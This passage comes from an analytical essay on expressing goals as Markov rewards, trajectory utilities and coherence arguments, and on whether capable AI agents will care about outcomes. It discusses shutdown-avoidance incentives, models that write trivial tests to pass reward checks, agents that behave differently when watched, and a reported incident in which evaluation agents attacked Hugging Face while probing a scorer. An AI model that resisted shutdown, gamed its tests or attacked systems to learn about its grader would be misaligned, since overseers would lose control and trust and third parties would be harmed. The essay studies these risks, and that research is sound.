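| Switch, stay, stay | B, B, B |
| Switch, stay, switch | B, B, A |
| Switch, switch, stay | B, A, A |
| Switch, switch, switch | B, A, B |

For each kind of utility function, count the plans that some function of that kind makes the unique best:

| What the utility depends on | Plans it can single out |
|---|---|
| The final state | 0 |
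| A sum of rewards for states | 2 |
| A sum of rewards for states and actions | 5 |
| The whole sequence of states | 8 |
| Observations only, from a sensor that can't tell A from B | 0 |
| Actions and observations, with the same sensor | 8 |

Four plans end in A and four in B, so a utility on the final state always leaves at least four plans tied for best. A summed reward on states depends only on how many steps the agent spends in each state, so it can make only two plans uniquely best. The best plan is to stay in A throughout if A has the higher reward, or to switch to B at once and stay there if B does.

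Letting the reward depend on the action as well adds three plans, but it doesn't reach all eight. Consider "stay, switch, stay". It collects one reward for staying in A, one for switching away from A and one for staying in B. Its total is exactly halfway between the totals of "stay, stay, switch" and "switch, stay, stay", so at least one of those does as well. Two other plans, "stay, switch, switch" and "switch, switch, stay", collect the same three rewards in a different order and always tie. (Discounting would break that tie, but it wouldn't help "stay, switch, stay".)

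The last two rows differ because all eight plans produce the same observations but different records of the agent's own actions.

Besides picking out a best plan, a goal ranks the others. If we allow ties, there are 545,835 ways to rank eight plans. A utility on the whole sequence of states can produce all of them. A utility on the final state can produce only three, because state A can be better than state B, worse, or equally good. A summed reward on states also produces only three, because it ranks plans by the time they spend in the better state, if there is one.

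If the state includes a clock, a summed reward can favour A at the first step and B at the second, and so make any chosen sequence score highest. It still can't produce every ranking of sequences. Suppose the owner wants the agent to remain in whichever state it enters first, so that A, A, A and B, B, B both rank above every other sequence. The rewards of these two sequences add up to the same total as those of A, A, B and B, B, A, because at each step one sequence in each pair is in A and the other is in B. At least one of the sequences she dislikes must therefore score at least as high as one of those she wants.

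### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

This kind of failure is the subject of a paper by researchers at DeepMind and two universities. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning agent, Bob, using only a Markov reward. They ask what a task is before asking whether a reward can express it. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behaviour, but it doesn't settle whether walking into a fire is worse than standing still. They therefore consider three kinds of task:

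- A set of acceptable policies, each of which should be better than every policy outside the set.
- A ranking of policies, which may leave some of them uncompared.
- A ranking of trajectories of a given length, which may also be incomplete.

Their main theorem is that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward expresses. A single example with two states and two actions proves it for all three. To see how it works, suppose a robot visits the kitchen and then the hall, and can mop or vacuum each. The owner wants it to use each tool once, and doesn't mind which room gets which. Let $k$ and $h$ be the rewards in the kitchen and the hall, with a subscript for the tool, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor. Then

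$$(k_{\text{mop}}+\gamma h_{\text{vac}})+(k_{\text{vac}}+\gamma h_{\text{mop}})=(k_{\text{mop}}+\gamma h_{\text{mop}})+(k_{\text{vac}}+\gamma h_{\text{vac}}).$$

The two acceptable plans are on the left and the two unacceptable ones are on the right. The two sides have equal totals, so the acceptable plans can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones. A trajectory utility, however, can give 1 to each acceptable plan and 0 to the others.

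Some failures are less serious because they arise only when acceptable plans must tie. Suppose the owner accepts anything except vacuuming both rooms. If all three acceptable plans must be equally good, the equation makes the fourth equally good too. If they only have to be better than the fourth, she can give a reward of 1 for each room the robot mops. Ignoring the discount, mopping both rooms then earns 2, mopping one earns 1 and mopping neither earns 0. Abel and colleagues treat the version with ties as standard but study both. This example has 15 possible non-empty sets of acceptable plans. By my calculation from the equation, a Markov reward can express nine of them if ties are required and 13 if they aren't.

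Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give an exact condition for the version with ties. A set of policies is the set of optimal policies for some Markov reward if and only if it consists of every policy that chooses only permitted actions, for some choice of at least one permitted action in each state. Given such a choice, a reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for all others makes exactly those policies optimal. Conversely, all optimal policies for a Markov reward agree on how much each action in each state is worth, so the permitted actions are the ones worth most.

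If each list contains a single action, the same reward makes any chosen policy optimal, provided the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. This is the Markov form of the triviality construction. Markov rewards can therefore explain a great deal of behaviour when the only question is which single policy is best. But no Markov reward can make a random policy the only optimal one. If playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is optimal, then always playing rock is optimal too.

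Both papers discuss a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction it picks. If "always north" and "always east" are both optimal, then north and east are both permitted in every cell. A robot that goes north in some cells and east in others is therefore also optimal, even though it changes direction.

In this argument, a policy is optimal only if it is the best from every cell, including cells the robot would never reach. This requirement matters when the robot always starts in the bottom-left corner and must go either north the whole way or east the whole way. You can then tell from its position which way it set off, so a reward for going north in the left-hand column and east in the bottom row makes every zigzag route worse than the two straight ones. If the robot can start anywhere, its position is no longer enough to tell which way it set off, and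 it needs to remember its first move.

Alice doesn't have to find such failures by trial and error. Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a task in a known, finite environment, or reports that there is none. Let $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later times discounted. The value of the policy is

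$$V(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

The numbers $\rho_\pi$ don't depend on the reward, so a demand such as "$\pi_1$ must be better than $\pi_2$" is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and standard linear programming can solve a list of them. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm compares each one only with unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. That is enough because any unacceptable policy can be improved one state at a time until it becomes acceptable, and the last unacceptable policy along the way differs from an acceptable one in a single state. The method works only if rewards can take any value. If Alice may use only a few fixed values, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm solves it in general.

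Abel and colleagues also ran the algorithm on random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, testing 200 sets of acceptable policies at each setting. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, which fits the grid example, where the acceptable policies disagree in every cell.

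With four states and three actions, there are 81 deterministic policies and about $2.4\times10^{24}$ non-empty sets of them. Under Skalse and Abate's condition, at most 2401 of those sets are expressible, because there are only $7^4=2401$ ways to choose which actions are permitted in each state. But most of the $2.4\times10^{24}$ sets are arbitrary collections of dozens of policies that nobody would want, so this fraction is a poor guide to how often a designer will want a set that can't be expressed.

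### Risk, fairness and unused possibilities

Skalse and Abate are more interested in tasks that people do want. They argue that training rarely finds the best policy and must compare imperfect ones, so they ask when a Markov reward can reproduce a whole ranking of policies. $U_\pi$ does badly by this standard because it gives a score of 0 both to a robot that makes one slip after a thousand correct steps and to one that never does anything right.

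One of Skalse and Abate's examples is aversion to risk. An owner might prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 points or nothing, although the gamble is worth more on average. Economists represent such preferences by applying a curved function, such as a square root, to the total. The certain option then scores $\sqrt5\approx2.24$ and the gamble scores $\tfrac12\sqrt{11}\approx1.66$. But if the robot has already earned 100 points, the certain option scores $\sqrt{105}\approx10.25$ and the gamble about 10.27, so the gamble is now better. The right choice depends on past earnings, which a Markov reward can't take into account unless the state records them. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories the same way, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, one total is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. A Markov reward therefore can't,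 in general, represent a curved function of another Markov reward's total, but a utility defined over trajectories can.

A Markov reward cannot express some standards of fairness. Suppose a robot can clean one of two tenants' flats each day, and the owner judges a policy by how many cleanings a day the worse-off tenant can expect. Always cleaning the same flat scores 0, while tossing a coin each day to choose the flat scores a half. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can combine several rewards only by adding them up with fixed weights. This excludes the owner's rule, as well as rules that give one reward absolute priority over another.

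A trajectory utility can't represent the owner's rule either. If there is only one day, the coin toss leads to one of the same two trajectories as the policies that score 0, and a mixture of policies can't have a higher expected utility than the best policy in it. Machina's mother, who has one treat and two children, similarly prefers tossing a coin to simply giving the treat to either child.

Skalse and Abate's third class of tasks concerns what an agent could do. For example, a robot that must "always be able to return to the start" has to avoid places from which it couldn't return, but it never has to go back. A designer can list those places for one building and penalise the robot for entering them, but the list would be wrong for a building with different doors. They prove that no single Markov reward expresses a task of this kind in every environment, unless the task doesn't really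 depend on what is possible. Trajectory utilities have the same problem, because a robot can go through the same sequence of states and actions in two buildings when only one has a way back that the robot never uses. The utility function would also need the building's layout as an input.

### A ranking of ways to specify goals

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of writing down an objective. For each one, they ask which rankings of policies it can produce in a given finite environment. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if it can produce every ranking that the other can, in every environment. This gives only a partial order, because two formalisms can each do something the other can't. They prove that this is true of the five in the following table, each of which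 can express a task that the other four can't:

| Formalism | How it scores a policy | Example of a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Limit average reward | The average reward per step in the long run | Keep the floor clean most of the time, however long it takes to start |
| Linear temporal logic | The probability that a statement about the trajectory is true | Eventually visit the kitchen and never enter the study |
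| Reward machine | Discounted rewards that can depend on a limited memory | Visit room A and then room B |
| Regularised reward | Discounted rewards, adjusted for how random the agent's choices are | Guard a building without becoming predictable |
| Outer nonlinear reward | Any function of the expected discounted total | Make the expected number of visits as close to three as possible |

Trajectory utilities, which Subramani and colleagues call functions from trajectories to real numbers, include several other kinds of goal as special cases. A statement in temporal logic is true or false of a trajectory, so it is a utility function with two values. The total reward from a reward machine depends only on the trajectory, so it is also a trajectory utility.

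The last two rows of the table go beyond trajectory utilities. Suppose a robot chooses once between a route with no visits and a route with six. Tossing a coin gives an expected three visits, so it is the best policy under the last goal in the table. No utility on trajectories can rank the coin toss above both routes. A designer could penalise each trajectory by how far its number of visits is from three, but the coin toss would then score as badly as either route. A designer who says "about three visits" may not have noticed that she has to choose between these two goals.

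Scoring policies directly with any function allows still more rankings, and an arbitrary ordering of policies allows every ranking. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive formalisms is practical to optimise in general. They also warn that most methods for learning a reward from human feedback assume a Markov reward, so they can misrepresent what people want. The trade-off resembles the one in the two-state world. Sums of rewards on states can't express many reasonable goals, but we learn something about an agent when one of them fits its behaviour.

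### Money and a cycle of fruit

Economists have a standard example of behaviour that no sensible goal is supposed to explain. A trader prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for each improvement. She starts with an apple and 100 cents. She pays to swap the apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple, and ends up with an apple and 97 cents.

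Whether her trades count as a mistake under a utility function depends on the function's domain. If it scores only the fruit she holds at the end, going round the cycle is as good as doing nothing. A function that values all three fruits equally makes every trade acceptable. No utility function on fruit can produce her strict preferences, but unless she cares about the cents she gives up, her behaviour doesn't show that her preferences are strict.

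To condemn the cycle, the state has to include money, and the function has to value it. Let $v$ be the value of each fruit and $c$ the value of a cent. If no trade makes her worse off, then

$$v(\text{cherry})-c\ge v(\text{apple}),\quad v(\text{banana})-c\ge v(\text{cherry}),\quad v(\text{apple})-c\ge v(\text{banana}).$$

Adding these inequalities gives $-3c\ge0$. A state-based utility can therefore explain her trades if and only if money is worthless or unwelcome to her ($c\le0$).

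A trader whose utility is defined over the whole sequence can go round the cycle even if she values money. Suppose she enjoys the trading and values a complete round at 5 cents. She ends with 97 cents and 5 cents' worth of enjoyment, which is better than the 100 cents she started with. People pay for carousel rides for the same reason, although the ride ends where it began.

Some of her behaviour is still predictable despite her enthusiasm for trading. She can afford only 33 rounds, so if she wants more than that, she has a reason to accept free trades. She then values cents as a means, even if she doesn't value them for themselves. A coherence argument therefore has content as long as some resource is useful to the agent and the agent doesn't care how it spends that resource. A biologist could make both assumptions about a bacterium searching for food and predict that it won't use more energy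 than it needs to, a prediction that, unlike $U_\pi$, could turn out to be false.

### How finely to describe an outcome

The trader could also defend her choices without mentioning enjoyment, by saying that an apple chosen over a banana is a different outcome from an apple turned down for a cherry. Each fruit appears in two choices, so the three fruits become six outcomes. We can give utility 1 to the three she chooses and 0 to the three she turns down, so her preferences no longer form a cycle or violate transitivity.

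This applies Broome's advice about context without limit, and the philosopher James Dreier pointed out that the conditions on rational preference then rule nothing out. He also thought it misleading to say that decision theory tells people to maximise expected utility, because anyone who satisfies the conditions already does so and anyone who doesn't has no utility function to maximise. On his view, the useful advice is to satisfy the conditions, but that advice is empty if nobody can break them.

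Another drawback of redescription is that completeness then requires the trader to have preferences that no behaviour could reveal. Six outcomes make 15 pairs, but she can only ever face three of those pairs as choices. Nobody can offer her "an apple chosen over a banana" as an alternative to "a cherry chosen over an apple", because each description already specifies the fruit she turned down.

Broome's own answer is to treat two outcomes as distinct only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. The mother's preference passes this test if fairness is a good reason to care how a child got the treat. The trader's defence probably fails, since the availability of a banana seems to be no reason to value an apple more.

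Broome's rule gives the conditions content again, but they are no longer purely about consistency, because someone has to decide which preferences are reasonable. The rule also helps more with judging agents than with predicting them, since a badly trained robot might really care whether a banana was on the table even if, under the rule, it shouldn't.

### Simplicity and the rest of the policy

Another way to make goals informative is to prefer simple utility functions. $U_\pi$ contains a copy of $\pi$, so describing it takes about as long as describing the policy. A goal is informative when its description is much shorter than a description of the behaviour it explains. For example, the rules of chess, a method of searching for good moves and the goal "win" together take far less space than a table of what a strong program plays in every position.

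Simple behaviour doesn't always come from a simple goal. "Spin on the spot" is a very short policy, and adding a goal and a planner would only make the description longer. *Agents and Devices* turns this comparison into a test of whether a system's behaviour fits better with the pursuit of a goal or with a direct rule from inputs to outputs. The result depends partly on the language of the description, since "keep the floor clean" is short only in a language that already has a word for floors. Goals about states aren't necessarily simpler than goals about trajectories, since "never break a promise" is as short as "have a clean floor at six o'clock".

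It also helps to know what an agent would do in situations that haven't arisen. If we have seen the agent stay in A three times in the two-state world, it may prefer A, or it may stay wherever it is. We can't tell which from a single run, which makes it hard for any machine to learn a person's values by watching her. If we push the agent into B, an agent that prefers A will switch back, while an agent that stays wherever it is will remain in B.

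An agent that looks only at the current state could follow four rules. Two of them head for a particular state and remain there, and a summed reward on states explains both. The other two are "always stay" and "always switch", and either is optimal from both starting states only if that reward is the same in A and B. Only the first two rules are therefore open to an agent that acts optimally and cares which state it is in, so knowing the full policy can rule out this kind of goal. It cannot rule out $U_\pi$, which is defined using what $\pi$ would do after every possible history.

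## Whether capable agents will care mainly about outcomes

Many arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous include the prediction that an agent with almost any goal, whether making paperclips or curing a disease, will usually do better with more money and computing power, and worse if someone switches it off. This idea is known as *instrumental convergence*. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's statement of it, that having certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals.

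The prediction that an agent will avoid being switched off assumes that the agent cares about what happens later. A goal about the future gives it a reason to avoid being switched off, but a robot that cares only about making the right movement now has no such reason. A goal about many future moments gives the same reason as a goal about a single future state. But the prediction can fail if the agent cares more about how it acts now than about what its actions lead to.

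### What Shah's argument establishes

Some people seemed to derive this assumption from consistency alone. The argument is that a very intelligent agent won't have preferences that others can exploit, so it will satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, maximise expected utility, and therefore seek resources. Shah objected in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that every policy maximises some utility function on histories. He concluded that we can't infer that an agent has goals from knowing only that it is intelligent.

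Shah's claim is weaker than the claim that advanced AI won't have goals. He agrees that nobody would build a superintelligent robot that only twitches, but he says this follows from facts about the people who build robots, not from a theorem. He also expects an agent with an explicitly written utility function to pursue goals most of the time, because such a function has to be fairly simple. A year later he wrote that people will probably build goal-directed agents, and that arguments for AI risk rest on intuitions rather than provable theorems.

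In a later comment, Shah asked readers to imagine a deterministic universe that an AI can predict perfectly. In that universe, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies little more than that the AI's preferences are transitive. If the AI would be just as dangerous there, the danger can't come from how it handles lotteries, and it is hard to see how transitivity alone could make it dangerous.

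Shah was partly responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, but Yudkowsky may have been making a different claim. One reviewer of Shah's post read Yudkowsky as claiming that *if* an agent pursues goals, expected utility is the right way to model it. That is compatible with Shah's conclusion, but it doesn't explain why we should expect the agent to pursue goals.

### When consistency predicts that an agent keeps its options open

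The AI researcher Alex Turner showed in 2021 that we can infer something about an agent's behaviour from its consistency, depending on what its preferences are about. Suppose a robot starts next to its off switch. If it presses the switch, it stays off. Otherwise it takes two more steps, and at each step it can go to room A, B or C, or stay in its current room.

The robot can end in one of four states: off, A, B or C. There are $4!=24$ ways to assign four different utilities to these states, and "off" gets the highest utility in only $3!=6$ of them. In the other 18, the robot does best by leaving the switch alone, since it can then go to the room with the highest utility.

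If the utility function instead scores a whole sequence of states, the robot is off in only one possible sequence and stays on in nine. If the function scores the robot's record of its actions and observations, there are nine possible records with the robot off and nine with it on. Turner's model has the agent choose an action at every step, whatever state it is in. We can therefore imagine that the robot still issues one of three commands at each step after it switches off, although they have no effect.

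| What the utility scores | Outcomes if off | Outcomes if on | Share of reassignments in which staying on is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final states | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Sequences of states | 1 | 9 | 9/10 |
| Actions and observations | 9 | 9 | 1/2 |

Turner extended this kind of count from utility functions to preferences. If we relabel the outcomes in a consistent set of preferences, we relabel the corresponding utility function in the same way, so the fractions are the same for both. If we know only that the robot has consistent preferences over final states, and we treat all the reassignments as equally likely, we should give a probability of 3/4 to its staying on. If its preferences are over actions and observations, knowing that they are consistent doesn't help us predict whether it will stay on.

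"Typical" here means typical among all the reassignments of a utility function's values. Turner's result doesn't cover how often people or training will produce each one. A designer can choose one of the six in which "off" is best. The count also depends on which differences between outcomes we include. If the record ends when the robot switches off, there is one record with the robot off and nine with it on, and the tendency to stay on reappears.

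In this example, the robot is more likely to stay on when its utility function is defined over sequences of states rather than final states. This tendency disappears only when the utility function can also assign value to commands that have no effect. So some goals about whole trajectories still give an agent an incentive to avoid shutdown.

An agent can also keep its options open without taking over the world. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow uses decision theory to study agents whose desires are chosen at random. He finds some bias towards choices that leave more options later, but thinks such biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's conclusion that superintelligence will probably lead to catastrophe.

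### Grace's case for a pressure towards goals

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that consistency can make some behaviours more likely than others, even if it doesn't logically rule any out. She also points out that conflicting preferences can produce behaviour that looks consistent to an observer. For example, two couples may each be sitting in a parked car, one because they enjoy sitting there together and the other because they can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are standing still, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument.

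Her example of an AI with conflicting preferences is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for \$5 a week. It upgrades to a \$7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a \$1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays \$6 a week, a dollar more than at first, and can't go to the morning classes. If the assistant wanted a good membership and low costs, and weighed them differently each time, it has a reason to change how it chooses, even though an observer could say that it wanted exactly this sequence of purchases.

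An agent with inconsistent preferences might correct itself, its makers might correct it, or it might lose out to more consistent competitors. Grace expects the corrected agent to resemble the original, but with less internal conflict. For example, if it used to value a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls, it may settle on twelve. It is unlikely to start valuing one particular sequence of trades above everything else. Since it wastes less, it will usually be better at getting what it wants.

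This seems plausible, but it doesn't show that the agent will come to care mainly about outcomes. If correction leaves an agent similar to how it started, an agent with conflicting preferences about keeping promises should become more consistent about keeping them. Grace's argument explains how a loose concern for outcomes could become a strict one, but not why the agent would stop caring about how it acts.

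Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure toward consistency is. Humans still make inconsistent choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. Some odd preferences are also consistent, so the agent itself has no reason to change them. For example, an agent might value red balls more on Tuesdays. Its owner may still want to change it when it pays \$15 for a ball she wouldn't buy for \$13.

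In a comment on Grace's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that nobody knows what it means for a real agent to maximise expected utility. If we define an agent's preferences by its behaviour, every agent counts as maximising expected utility. If we define them by what happens inside the agent, we need to say which internal features count as preferences, and Grace doesn't. Ngo compared utility to health points in computer games. A character dies when its health points reach zero, and we could prove theorems about the value of having more of them, but a doctor can't measure them in a real patient.

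Another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that it would be a great advance if someone proved that doctors deciding whom to treat first should act as though patients had health points. Ngo agreed that the concept could help with such decisions, but thought it would mislead anyone designing an artificial liver, who needs to understand cells and tissues. By analogy, expected utility may help predict what a consistent agent will choose, but it won't explain why training produced an agent with one set of preferences and not another.

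Shah and Grace disagree less than their titles suggest. Grace distinguished between having goals weakly, where outcomes sometimes influence a decision, and pursuing them consistently and effectively. Shah accepted that her argument makes sense for agents that already have goals weakly. But he doubted that being intelligent implies having goals at all, and he questioned whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cared about anything. In April 2021, Grace wrote an AI Impacts summary that Shah approved, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* It says that a system that is already goal-directed faces some pressure towards consistency, and arguably towards goals.

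Part of the confusion came from the title of Shah's post, which originally said "imply" where it now says "entail". Rob Bensinger suggested the change because people often use "imply" to mean "make more likely".

### Yudkowsky's argument from training

Yudkowsky commented under Shah's post in 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and said he thought Shah had missed the original argument. He argued that nearly all reinforcement learning grades later outcomes, so training will penalise circular strategies like the fruit trader's. An agent could in principle have an unlimited preference for histories full of circular trades, but training would eliminate it. Yudkowsky thinks evolution did the same to animals, and that this is why most of them behave as though they rank their options.

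How well training removes a preference for detours depends on how much detours lower the agent's grade. Suppose a delivery robot has ten steps to reach a door six steps away, and a detour round the block takes three. With one detour it arrives at step nine. With two it would need twelve steps, so it fails. If the grade depends only on arriving in time, training will eliminate a preference for endless detours, but a preference for one can survive because a single detour doesn't lower the grade. If the grade also fell with every step, training would eliminate that preference too.

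In reply, another commenter divided the argument into two parts:

- The agent cares about outcomes, for some reason that the argument has to supply.
- If it cares about outcomes and is highly capable, it will seek resources and resist interference.

Yudkowsky's point about training is a reason to believe the first part. The commenter accepted it as valid and strongly expects powerful AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But no theorem guarantees this, and the commenter thinks the lack of a guarantee matters for alignment, because designers might be able to build an agent that also cares about something else, such as leaving people in control. Someone else objected that "coherence arguments" had always included arguments about training. That objection is only about what the term covers, and the argument needs both parts either way.

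The second part doesn't follow automatically either. *contra strong coherence* grants that for an agent with enough information and control of a computer, the plan that maximises the expected number of paperclips typically involves taking over the world, but it questions whether anyone will build a system that searches for that plan. An earlier commenter noted that chess programs became superhuman without shutting down other programs to free up computing power. Shah made a similar point about Google Maps, which plans routes but doesn't try to acquire anything. The reply was that Google Maps plans only within a model that people gave it, while a generally intelligent agent would learn a model of the whole world, including its own hardware.

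Another reply described how a chess program might shut down other programs without having any information about them. When a computer runs out of memory, its operating system may close any running program to free some. Suppose a neural network controls how the chess program searches, and training rewards it for winning. If a very broad early search fills the memory and the system closes some other program, the chess program can use the freed memory to search further. It would then win more often, so training could reinforce broad early searches. A programmer could prevent this by capping the chess program's memory, so the example is better evidence about what training rewards than about what a goal requires.

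### Traders who don't want money

The commenter who had divided the argument in two also described a class of high-school students trading in a play stock market. The students don't care about ending up with play money. They want the prices to show numbers they find funny, such as 69, so the market will be full of obvious opportunities for profit that nobody takes. The reply was that such students would soon run out of money, and consistent traders would come to dominate the market.

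Suppose a share is worth 50, and a student with 1,000 in play money repeatedly buys one at 69 and sells it at 50. She loses 19 each time, and after 50 rounds she has only 50 left and can't afford another share at 69. But she loses this money only if someone sells to her at 69 and buys back at 50. If even one student wants profit, that student will gradually acquire everyone's money, but if no one does, the money moves around the class and the students can keep setting odd prices.

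A market can force consistency on traders who don't want profit, but only if someone does want it and the losers can't get more money. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes markets and evolution as slow methods of selection that can be effective because they use real results. Even then, surviving traders don't have to value money for its own sake, since a charity that wants to buy mosquito nets has as much reason to avoid losses as a miser does.

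### Training on results and training on steps

The commenter who accepted Yudkowsky's point about training mentioned *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks the result of each attempt. The program might compare a final answer with the known solution, or run tests on a piece of code. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described training its model R1-Zero this way. The model received rewards for correct final answers and for laying out its reasoning in a required format, but not for individual steps of the reasoning.

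Training of this kind may become more important. The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton predicted in 2025 that new agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from experience. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* accepts the prediction but strongly disputes that Silver and Sutton already know how to make such agents care about human welfare.

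The alternative is *process-based* training, which scores each step on its merits when the agent takes it. Let $h$ be the history so far, $a$ the next step, $R$ the grade for the final result and $A(h,a)$ a reviewer's approval of the step. The two methods favour steps with high values of

$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid h,a]\qquad\text{and}\qquad A(h,a)$$

respectively. Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and its grade is 1 if the program passes the tests. With thorough tests it passes 60% of the time, and with trivial tests it always passes. Training on the result favours trivial tests, at 1 against 0.6. A reviewer who gives thorough tests 0.9 and trivial ones 0.1 reverses this, provided that the model gains nothing at the first step from what happens later.

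A Google DeepMind team that included Shah tried this process-based method in 2025 under the name MONA. In one experiment, which used a similar task, ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were easier to pass, while MONA avoided this.

Process-based training still takes outcomes into account, because the reviewer approves a step partly for what she expects it to achieve. But the agent isn't rewarded for consequences she doesn't foresee, so it gains nothing from clever ways to cheat or from good ideas that she fails to recognise. Losing those good ideas gives companies a reason to prefer training on results. DeepSeek also tried scoring individual steps, and reported that the benefits were too small to justify the extra computation.

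Current practice therefore gives some support to Yudkowsky's claim, since training on results selects for whatever raises the grade, including steps that nobody thought to reward. But the graded results usually occur within a single task, so a model can do very well on tests without caring what its code does next year. Training can also leave preferences about conduct unchanged. If a robot refuses to open its owner's letters, and the letters never help with its training tasks, refusing doesn't lower its grade. But if it fails one task in ten because it needed information in the letters, training works against the refusal, unless the grader penalises opening them.

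Yudkowsky offered the Hugging Face attack as evidence that training produces agents that pursue outcomes. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had taken part in the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. The agents coordinated a long series of steps to get information they could use later, which is hard to reconcile with caring only about their next action. But we can't tell from this whether they valued a high score for itself, wanted to complete the task they had been given, or had learned that investigating the scorer tends to help.

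### Telling a goal from a habit

An agent that values an outcome should change its behaviour when a different action would bring that outcome about. Training usually rewards the same actions in similar situations, so a useful test has to separate the action from the result. Suppose three robots have learned to clean floors equally well. One values clean floors, one has a habit of scrubbing, and one values its grade. They should behave differently in new situations, even though they behaved identically in training:

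| Situation | Values clean floors | Habit of scrubbing | Values its grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The floor is already spotless, and the grade depends on the floor | Leaves it alone | Scrubs it anyway | Leaves it alone |
| A dog will muddy the floor after grading unless the robot shuts the door | Shuts the door | Scrubs and leaves | Scrubs and leaves |
| A better robot will clean the floor, but only if this one switches itself off, and a robot that is off gets no grade | Switches itself off | Scrubs | Scrubs to get a grade |

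In the last case, the robot that values clean floors is the one that accepts shutdown, so resisting shutdown is not a reliable sign of caring about outcomes. It would be better evidence if the robot resisted shutdown when that would leave the floor dirty and accepted it when that would leave the floor cleaner.

The tests work only if the robot understands the situation. A robot that values clean floors but doesn't know about the dog will also leave the door open, so testers should first check what the robot expects to happen. A robot that values its grade may shut the door if it suspects someone is still watching. Testers would therefore need to vary whether the robot believes anyone will see the result, and include some outcomes that matter only after it expects all grading to be over.

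*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) proposes a general standard for interpreting such results, under which a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as maximising some utility function. Shah replied that this standard is too broad for deciding what is dangerous, because many people without technical knowledge predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something. His objection is weaker if the tester compares specific predictions, as in the table. We would expect a robot that wants clean floors to shut the door, but not one that just scrubs when it sees a floor.
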